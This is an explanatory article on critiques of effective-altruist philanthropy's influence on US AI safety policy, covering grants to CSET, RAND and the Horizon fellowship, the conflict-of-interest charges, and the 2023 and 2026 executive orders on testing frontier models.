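# Critiques of effective-altruist and philanthropic influence on AI safety policy

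## The donors, the organisations they fund and the critics

Since the mid-2010s, philanthropists connected with effective altruism have funded much of the research and policy advice on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how money and careers can do the most good. The best known of these funders is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Its grants support think tanks in Washington, groups that warn the public about AI, and a programme that places technology specialists in Congress and federal agencies. Since 2023, journalists, researchers and politicians have argued that this money gives a few donors too much say over how the United States regulates AI.

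### Effective altruism and its turn to AI

Effective altruism (EA) began in 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the aim was to work out which causes saved the most lives or did the most good per dollar. Followers therefore compare whole causes as well as single charities. Coefficient Giving (2025) asks how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply, how little money other donors already give to it, and how much more money could achieve. Malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare were early favourites. The movement later gained influence in Silicon Valley. Scribner (2026) recounts in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI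 bogeyman* that its standard-bearer there was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, until his fraud conviction damaged both his reputation and the movement's.

Longtermism is the view that protecting people who will live in the far future is a leading moral priority. Its defenders reason that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live, and that future people could vastly outnumber those alive today. If present choices can affect whether those people exist and how well they live, then slightly reducing the chance of a disaster that would destroy humanity's long-term prospects may outweigh large benefits to people now. The argument is weakest where it relies on forecasts. Campos and Schiff note in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that some of the dangers can only appear in the future, so donors get little feedback on whether their strategy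 works. Many effective altruists are not longtermists, and Coefficient Giving still funds work on lead poisoning, vaccines and housing.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, which might include a permanent global tyranny that everyone survived. A war that killed hundreds of millions would not qualify if civilisation could recover from it. Among existential risks, Open Philanthropy has spent most visibly in Washington on engineered pandemics and advanced AI, so its "AI" programmes there often cover biosecurity as well.

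Worry about AI is older than the effective altruism movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, at first to speed up the arrival of an AI more capable than humans at every cognitive task. According to Campos and Schiff, the institute reversed its aim in 2005, after its staff concluded that such a system might wipe out humanity. The institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's institute in Oxford developed two claims that still shape the field: that giving a very capable AI human values is an extremely hard technical problem, and that progress could at some point speed up sharply and leave little time to solve it. Critics have faulted the two institutes because only a minority of their people had a background in technical AI research. But the cause met effective altruists' test for choosing what to work on, because human survival was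 at stake, almost nobody was working on the problem, and modest sums could build a research field from nothing. Not all of them needed longtermism to reach this conclusion, since a danger expected within a few decades threatens people already alive. Coefficient Giving dates its funding of AI safety to 2015, and many effective altruists took jobs at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

### From the donors to Washington

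Moskovitz and Tuna give through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and the charity evaluator GiveWell. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017. Open Philanthropy investigates possible recipients and recommends grants, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money, so the same grant often appears in both organisations' records. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*, for example, lists the first fellowship grant.

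The largest Washington grant came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Open Philanthropy explained in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* that it expected governments to face demands to act on AI soon, and that it thought national-security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races. Among its doubts was that CSET might do harm by drawing regulators to AI too soon. It also wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director and a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, left. Matheny left for the Biden White House in 2021, but Open Philanthropy continued its support.

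CSET and Open Philanthropy report different figures for Open Philanthropy's 2021 grants to CSET. CSET announced $42 million, and Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Politico investigation that started the public dispute, gives the same figure. Open Philanthropy lists $8 million in January and $38.92 million in August. Both versions put CSET's total above $100 million.

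Matheny went on to run RAND, a large research organisation that later had a part in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. In April and May 2023 RAND received $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity. Bordelon reported that Matheny could spend both sums at his discretion. Another $5.2 million went in late 2022 to the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public letter in May 2023 warning of a "risk of extinction from AI."

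The fellowship at the centre of the dispute started with fifteen fellows. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,869,940 for them in January 2022, the "nearly $3 million" in Bordelon's article. The programme then carried Open Philanthropy's name, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, the nonprofit that now runs it, took it over later. Two fellows went to the Senate, one to Senator Martin Heinrich's office and one to a Commerce subcommittee. Three went to executive agencies. The other ten went to think tanks and similar bodies, including one to CSET, which Open Philanthropy already funded.

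Horizon has since grown well beyond that grant. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, records $30.1 million in grants to it from 2022 to 2024. It lists Good Ventures as the largest named funder, at $11.8 million in 2023. Granted AI's *Horizon Institute For Public Service* gives annual revenue of $13.1 million and assets of $20 million. By comparison, Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit.

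| Recipient | Date | Amount | Purpose | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| Fellowship, later Horizon's | January 2022 | $2.87 million | First cohort | Open Philanthropy |
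| Center for AI Safety | Late 2022 | $5.2 million | General support | Bordelon |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Risks from advanced AI | Bordelon |
| RAND | May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity | Bordelon |
| Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million | Grants from Good Ventures | Grantable |

About three quarters of the money in the table went to CSET, although Horizon has drawn most of the criticism. Horizon's current dependence on Moskovitz and Tuna is hard to measure. In 2024, it received $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable, according to Grantable. Both manage accounts from which individual donors direct gifts, and the public filings do not show which donor directed each gift. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Bordelon asked in 2023 what share of its funding came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon has other named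 backers, including the Packard Foundation and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, and it also makes grants. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), both of which also place fellows in Congress.

Coefficient Giving changed its name in 2025 as it began handling more money from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna. It says it has helped the couple give away more than $4 billion, and directed over $100 million from other donors in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025 by mid-November. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects far more to come. According to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Berger projects that AI fortunes will add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if OpenAI and Anthropic go public.

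### How a fellowship works

Zwetsloot had helped launch CSET, where he found it risky to hire people who knew the technology but had never worked in policy. The fellowship was meant to train them. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate the project because he had no nonprofit of his own, and that he ran it independently from the start. But the original terms, in Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, gave the grantmaker a formal role. Candidates applied to Open Philanthropy, the programme sought people with an interest or expertise in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, and a second term required the agreement of the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy.

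Horizon now selects the fellows. According to its call for the 2027 cohort, reprinted in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), selection involves written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. Those who pass train part-time from January to March, then spend about two months finding a host. Fellows decide which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and coaches them for interviews, and each office decides whether to take them. Most placements last a year, with the chance of a second.

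Horizon pays its fellows throughout the fellowship. The 2022 programme offered $70,000 to junior fellows and $105,000 to the rest. The 2027 rates are $78,000 and $130,000, with $190,000 or more for a new senior grade, plus benefits. The host directs and supervises the work. Open Philanthropy's terms listed "drafting legislation" and preparing hearings among a congressional fellow's tasks. A senator's office thus gets a full-time specialist without paying a salary, and the fellow gets a way into government. Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have gone on to full-time jobs in policy and government.

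In the executive branch, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from state and local governments, universities and certain nonprofits. The agency and the lending organisation agree in writing who pays, and the lending organisation may keep paying the person's full salary while they work for the agency.

Bordelon wrote that the same Act covers fellows on Capitol Hill, which appears to be a mistake. The Act applies to "federal agencies", and its definition includes executive departments, the courts and some bodies that serve Congress, such as the Library of Congress, but does not list the offices of senators and representatives or their committees. Those offices accept fellows under House and Senate rules, which allow an outside sponsor to pay them. The practice is common well beyond AI. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, sends fellows to Congress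 on a $95,000 stipend and describes them as employees of neither Congress nor the association. The distinction matters because congressional fellows are subject to the ethics rules of their chamber, while borrowed agency officials are subject to those of the executive branch.

### The critics and their three charges

The critics differ widely in background and politics. Brendan Bordelon of Politico brought the fellowships to public attention in October 2023, when three senators leading the Senate's work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, studies how fear of AI spreads through the media and has added up what donors spend on it. Academics concerned with present harms, such as bias, misinformation and the loss of privacy, include Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University,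 who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Republican politicians joined later and more loudly. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, calls the donors and organisations that warn of AI catastrophe a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and in September 2026 the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". On the left, writers such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see both the hope of building a godlike AI and the fear of it as products of the same elite ideology.

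These critics are not allies, and some of their complaints conflict. Raji told Bordelon that the rules the network favours would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Scribner, Sacks objects that the rules would handicap American AI companies against foreign rivals. The critics' arguments can be reduced to three charges, each of which needs different evidence.

One charge is that funded fellows have a conflict of interest, meaning that the interests of whoever pays or backs them could sway how they carry out their duty to the public. The charge rests on the fellows' position, because the donors have had ties to AI companies, and it can hold even if every fellow is honest and none was swayed. Testing it requires looking at who pays, what the donors stand to gain, and what the fellow works on.

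Critics also charge that the donors' money distorts policy. They say that attention to catastrophe crowds out action on harms that AI already causes, and that the proposed remedies favour large companies. Their main example is licensing, which would require companies to get government permission to develop advanced AI. The charge is hard to prove because it depends on what Congress and the agencies would have done without the grants.

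The third charge, that donors manufactured public alarm about AI, concerns voters and the press more than officials. To establish it, critics would have to show both that donors spent heavily on advocacy and that this spending made people afraid when using the technology, reading the news or listening to the companies that build it would not have.

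## Do funded government staff have a conflict of interest?

When Bordelon published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* in October 2023, Congress was stepping up its plans to regulate AI. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's chief lieutenants on AI, each had a Horizon fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had recently proposed licensing AI companies, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

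Bordelon learned less about the fellows' daily work. Photographs showed Rounds's and Heinrich's fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023, alongside technology executives and researchers. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides and the senator decided policy. Young's office said its fellow specialised in biosecurity and had "limited involvement in AI policymaking". A Senate Commerce aide said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories and research. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not reply.

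The charge that such fellows have a conflict of interest rests on four premises:

- The funder has a stake in how the government regulates AI.
- The fellows work on those rules.
- The funder can influence who becomes a fellow or what fellows do.
- The public does not know about the arrangement.

A fellow could have a conflict of interest even if the funding is disclosed, but secrecy would make the conflict worse, because lawmakers and voters who know who pays the fellow can take that into account.

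### The donors' stake in AI rules

Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from that year until 2021, according to Fortune (2025). Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Karnofsky's wife, Daniela Amodei, is Anthropic's president. When Bordelon wrote, Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI policy, held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. He is the most direct link between the fellowship and an AI company because he was also the fellowship's programme officer when it opened in 2021, as Open Philanthropy told applicants at the time.

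Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI grant paid for safety work and bought no shares, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any return on the Anthropic investment back into philanthropy.

Some of the ties have since loosened. Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board to concentrate on Open Philanthropy, according to the company's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff but initially stayed on its board. He explained in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that his role in funding decisions had been ambiguous, and that his marriage made the ambiguity matter more. Anthropic later hired him. In 2025 Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million by then, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington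 Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

The pledge and the transfer counter the suspicion that Moskovitz hoped to get richer, but they do not remove the financial stake, because a charity that owns Anthropic shares can give away more if the shares rise. A stake can also be non-financial. Tim Stretton, who directs congressional oversight work at the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, told Bordelon that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. Open Philanthropy described managing the long-term effects of AI as one of its top priorities, and said it was funding fellows partly because US policy would shape those effects. By Stretton's standard, it had a stake even if nobody connected with it profited.

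### What the fellows work on

Stretton also said that fellows should not draft legislation or educate lawmakers on topics where their backers could conceivably gain. Some fellows' work has come close to this. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows whose profiles on Horizon's website mention export controls on advanced chips, a policy that many effective altruists favour. One had worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The other, at the Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls, had studied how far they could reduce combined AI and biological risks. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying top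 chips. His office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

Other placements had little to do with the donors' interests in AI. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that one fellow helped run the health department's programme of free COVID tests and masks, and that others had studied technology infrastructure in Africa or checked AI tools for fairness. The premise therefore holds for only some fellows. Stretton's rule would also stop AI specialists from working on AI, even though offices usually take them on for help with it.

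### Who chooses the fellows

Zwetsloot told Bordelon that the programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Levine said that even while Open Philanthropy housed the programme, it "did not play an active role in screening, training, or placement of fellows". Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

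Open Philanthropy nevertheless considered whether applicants shared its priorities. In its first call for applicants, in 2021, it said it was looking for "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities", along with aptitude for policy work and some expertise. Applicants had to explain in writing how their plans fitted its goals. For the second cohort, Open Philanthropy (2022) dropped the word "longtermist" but still asked for alignment with its priorities in "AI, biosecurity, and other global risks".

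In the August 2022 document that Bordelon cited, Open Philanthropy wrote that it would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology. It added that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". The two statements are compatible, since someone can want to work on catastrophic risks while rejecting effective altruism or thinking the risks are small. But a programme that recruits this way will attract mostly people who think those risks are worth devoting a career to.

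Levine's denial covered who assessed the applications but not the criteria. Zwetsloot was describing Horizon's practice in 2023, when the wording was no longer on its website. The critics are therefore right that the funder's priorities influenced selection for the first two cohorts. There is less evidence on later cohorts, and it suggests the opposite. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic arguments about AI.

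There is much less evidence that the funder directs fellows' work. Horizon says that host offices set the work, and that it refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. That rule would not exclude a donor with a broader aim, such as Open Philanthropy's stated aim in 2021 of enlarging the community working "at the intersection of US policy and Open Philanthropy's longtermism-motivated work". A funder that helps choose people who share its concerns has little need to instruct them. Open Philanthropy also expected some fellows to move on to technology companies or effective-altruist organisations, and those fellows have a reason to stay on good terms with possible employers.

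### What the public can find out

Horizon publishes its fellows' backgrounds and placements, and Bordelon took many of his findings from its website. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, was more concerned about Horizon's funding. He said that paying fellows through Horizon suggested an attempt to mask their ties to Open Philanthropy, effective altruism or AI companies. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to pay for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices. Open Philanthropy advertised the programme under its own name during its first two years, which is difficult to reconcile with an intention to hide those ties.

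The sources of Horizon's money are harder to trace than its placements. Levine would not tell Bordelon how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first grant. Tax filings that Grantable compiled now show that Good Ventures supplied almost 99% of the grants they record for 2023. But about 58% of the money recorded for 2022 to 2024 came through Vanguard Charitable and two similar intermediaries, so its original donors remain unnamed.

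Horizon says that it takes no government or corporate money, according to the grants directory fundsforNGOs, and that its donors "span the ideological spectrum". Outsiders cannot check how much of its budget comes from each part of that spectrum.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by early 2026, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. The Washington Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Binghamton University also lists the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and the House committee on competition with China as placements. This spread makes it unlikely that Horizon serves one party, but a donor interested in AI policy would want fellows in both parties' offices.

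None of this shows that a fellow changed a decision. Bordelon wrote that fellows appeared to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills, but he identified no provision that a fellow had written or altered. The offices' assurances that senators decide for themselves do not rule out influence, because senators choose among options that their staff prepare. Fellows also approach offices that interest them, so a senator's existing work on AI may have attracted the fellow, rather than the fellow prompting the work.

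### Borrowed officials in the executive branch

In Ben Buchanan's case, the policy at issue is the set of restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and he became one of its main architects. Buchanan had run the project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, whose founding director, Jason Matheny, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Government records that the Washington Examiner obtained show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to bring Buchanan in. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly all of CSET's money, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic at about the time the two men entered government. In 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the restrictions.

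The details of Buchanan's case weaken the impression that a donor's think tank supplied an official who then helped the donor's company. Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, but the government reimbursed it every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. The first chip controls date from October 2022, and Anthropic's support for them more than two years later is no evidence that the company or its investor inspired them. Officials worried about China's military had their own reasons to want the controls.

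Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and had answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that links to CSET did not mean the centre or its donors had dictated anyone's views.

Buchanan still appeared to have a conflict of interest, because a former CSET colleague had hired him and he was on leave from a university whose AI policy centre depended on one donor. His compliance with the rules is a defence against an accusation of misconduct, but not against Stretton's complaint that the rules for congressional fellows allow too much.

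In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote about the issue to the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Departments of Commerce and Transportation, according to the committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had given agencies more than a hundred tasks. The White House announced in April 2024 that they had finished everything due by then, although they had hired only 150 people for AI work. Cruz suspected that borrowed staff had done the rest of the work. In the letter to the National Science Foundation, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), he asked for a list of everyone working there under the Act, their duties and their written agreements.

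Cruz's complaint about disclosure was well founded. Agencies do not have to report these assignments to the government's central personnel office, so outsiders cannot easily count them. The National Science Foundation had asked for money to support 1,630 such positions without naming the organisations the staff came from.

His evidence of improper influence was weaker. He cited a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying the salaries of AI fellows at the National Security Council and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. He concluded from this and an earlier report about Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, that "large AI technology companies" were steering policy from inside government. Moskovitz's shares in an AI company did not make his fellows its representatives. The practice also extended beyond effective altruism. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) noted that technology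 executives had earlier helped fund dozens of science jobs in the administration through the Act.

### Other sponsored fellowships

Levine and Zwetsloot both pointed out that TechCongress and AAAS also pay for technology specialists in Congress. Two months after his first article, Bordelon reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (2023) that AI companies were helping to fund the AAAS programme directly. AAAS had placed six AI fellows in Senate offices, including those of Heinrich and Rounds. About 35% of the money came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised OpenAI, had proposed the programme and helped to raise the money. AAAS said the companies had no say over who became a fellow or where fellows worked.

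Stretton called this a conflict of interest too, and compared it to large banks funding staff who work on the Banking Committee. The five companies sell AI products or the chips that run them, so the objection is stronger against the AAAS programme than against Horizon if it is about the funder's financial stake. But Horizon's first cohorts are more open to objection over how fellows were selected. When an applicant asked in 2021 how the new fellowship differed from TechCongress and AAAS, Open Philanthropy answered that it was "particularly excited" about applicants who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies. A critic who accepts the AAAS fellows but rejects Horizon's is therefore objecting more to the donors' ideas than to outside money.

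TechCongress has the strongest safeguards of the three. It began with money from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, but by 2023 it refused corporate donations. Its founder, Travis Moore, told Bordelon that an applicant who wanted to work only on AI was a "red flag". But both TechCongress and AAAS have taken money from Horizon. Cause IQ, which compiles data on nonprofits, lists a larger Horizon grant of $543,982 to the Federation of American Scientists, which funds technology staff in the White House and federal agencies. Horizon therefore partly funds some of the programmes that its defenders cite for comparison.

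### The shortage of technical staff

Supporters of the fellowships mainly argue that Congress needs the help. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on technical questions for more than two decades. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge, a charity that recommends Horizon to donors. It quotes Cruz himself as saying that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" with AI. While working on a cybersecurity bill as a congressional aide, Moore found nobody in Congress who could answer his technical questions and had to ask a large technology company. He later founded TechCongress.

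Companies remain ready to answer such questions. Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, Google spent $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. An office that turns down a Horizon fellow may therefore rely on a lobbyist, who has a clearer conflict of interest. But the shortage of AI expertise also makes a fellow's conflict matter more. Aides who know little about AI benefit most from a fellow's advice but are least able to check it, which weakens the kind of supervision Heinrich's office described.

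Fellowships do not end the shortage, since most fellows leave within a year or two. Moore said that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but fewer than a third could. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes privately funded fellows but asked Transformer why Congress relies on them when it could just hire staff itself. The Office of Technology Assessment cost $22 million a year when it closed. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, estimates that an equivalent would now cost closer to $100 million. Few politicians will argue for spending that much, because voters tend to assume that Congress has too many staff.

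## Does the money steer policy toward remote risks and large companies?

Critics who say that donors distort AI policy often conflate three claims: that the organisations they fund changed rules, that warnings of catastrophe crowded out action on harms AI already causes, and that the resulting rules favour the largest AI companies. Each could be true without the others. For example, a think tank might draft half of a regulation that costs big companies a lot of money, or it might change no rules but still take up time Congress could have spent on existing harms.

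### RAND and the 2023 executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" use of AI, on October 30, 2023. The order is a good test of whether the network changed rules, because RAND acknowledges contributing to it. Section 4 used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models to report their plans, security measures and test results to the government (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023).

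Bordelon reported in Politico in December 2023 that RAND staff had supplied some of the order's text. According to Senator Cruz's later summary of the article, a senior information scientist at RAND and several colleagues gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked on section 4 in particular. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* also says the article named RAND researchers among the main influences on the order's requirements. A RAND spokesperson answered that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Bordelon and the spokesperson agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much.

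It is less clear that Open Philanthropy's money made the difference. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist there, had worked together on technology and national security in Biden's White House, so officials there already knew them and could have asked for their help without any grant. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that the 2023 grants had no bearing on its recommendations and that strict guidelines keep funders from influencing its findings. Even if the donor did not dictate RAND's conclusions, the grants could have mattered by giving two former officials more staff and time to develop ideas that they and the donor already shared.

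Cruz was more specific in a letter to Matheny on September 13, 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024), writing that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" that Alstott had given a Senate subcommittee a year earlier. Much of the letter concerns online censorship, which Cruz accused RAND of supporting. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He gave RAND two weeks to explain its part in the drafting and name the staff involved.

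Anyone can check the claim about the six recommendations because both texts are public. Alstott made the recommendations in his own name, not RAND's, in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (September 19, 2023). Two of them concern companies that make synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus.

| Alstott's recommendation | Section 4 of the order |
|---|---|
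| Owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips report them, secure them and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. The Commerce Department proposes reports and identity checks for foreign customers only |
| Developers protect powerful models from theft, perhaps starting at models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above 10²⁶ operations report their security measures, with no minimum standard |
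| Independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results, and agencies write testing guidelines and build testing tools. Nobody gains the power to hold back a model |
| Companies and agencies get a "safe harbor" for sharing safety problems | No equivalent |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, check who their customers are | A framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and federally funded researchers must buy from sellers that follow it |
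| Sellers screen DNA above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers dangerous sequences, with no set length |

Five of Alstott's six subjects therefore appear in section 4, mostly in a weaker form. The largest gap is that the order replaced the independent review, which Alstott compared to the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches, with a duty to report. The cluster threshold was also looser. It was set at 10²⁰ operations per second, which meant 25,000 to 100,000 chips, since a leading AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 1 to 4 quadrillion operations per second, depending on the number format. Cruz was right that the subjects overlapped but wrong that the order captured all six recommendations.

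Overlap in subject matter is weak evidence of influence, because others had proposed some of the same measures long before. In 2010, the health department recommended a framework for screening DNA orders, according to CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*. The shared figure of 10²⁶ operations is stronger evidence, since two groups working separately would be unlikely to choose it by chance, but it does not show who took it from whom. Alstott testified only six weeks before Biden signed, when the drafting was probably well advanced, so he may have been proposing in public what he had already discussed with the White House. Or both may have taken the figure from someone else.

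The drafts that Bordelon reported are better evidence than any resemblance between the texts. Together with RAND's own statement, they make it likely that a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy helped shape section 4, but they do not show that the order would have lacked these provisions without the grants. The influence was short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

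### A similar plan from a hostile administration

The Trump administration, which has campaigned against effective altruism, later came to support testing advanced models before release. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar agreements. The White House was also drafting an executive order. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, attributes the draft partly to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company considered too dangerous to release to the public.

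The draft order gave the government 90 days to examine a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Trump backed away from it in May. On June 2 he signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days and let companies refuse. A source told Axios for *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) that David Sacks, who by then worked outside the White House, secured the shorter period and the voluntary terms while others pushed for a mandatory scheme. The order rules out using its testing provisions to create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

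Some of the tasks in Trump's order resemble those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Trump's order is narrower in scope, since a classified test of a model's hacking abilities determines whether the review applies. But the administration went beyond voluntary measures when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, a stronger step than anything in section 4 of Biden's order.

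Officials finished the testing framework in August and reviewed it with companies, but the White House decided to share the details only with participants, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). People briefed on the framework told Axios that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late September, the White House announced another order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles' *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’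 executive order and industry accord* (2026).

Officials with no sympathy for effective altruism thus found their own reasons to test models before release, which weakens the argument that only donors' money could explain section 4. But this does not show what would have happened without that money in 2023, when models were much worse at hacking and the case for testing depended more on forecasts. The later plan was also not wholly independent of the movement, since many effective altruists had gone to work at Anthropic, the company that warned about Mythos.

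### Did catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Deborah Raji, the Berkeley researcher, told Bordelon that the network's focus on speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". She feared it would draw lawmakers away from present harms, including threats to copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University said that Congress pays attention to technology only briefly, so "we get one shot" before lawmakers move on. On this view, spending committee time on AI-designed pandemics leaves less for discrimination by hiring software.

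Venkatasubramanian also asked how likely the predicted catastrophes were and what the predictions were based on. The crowding-out argument depends on the answer, because shifting attention to a remote danger does harm only if that danger deserves less attention than it gets. Someone who expects a catastrophe within twenty years would consider the same shift overdue.

Hiday, replying for RAND, said that analysts "can, and should" discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI. A CSET spokesperson said that some of its researchers emphasise present harms, and Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy said that it funded many groups that did not particularly share its concern about catastrophe. These replies show that think tanks can work on both subjects, but they do not address Venkatasubramanian's point about Congress's limited time.

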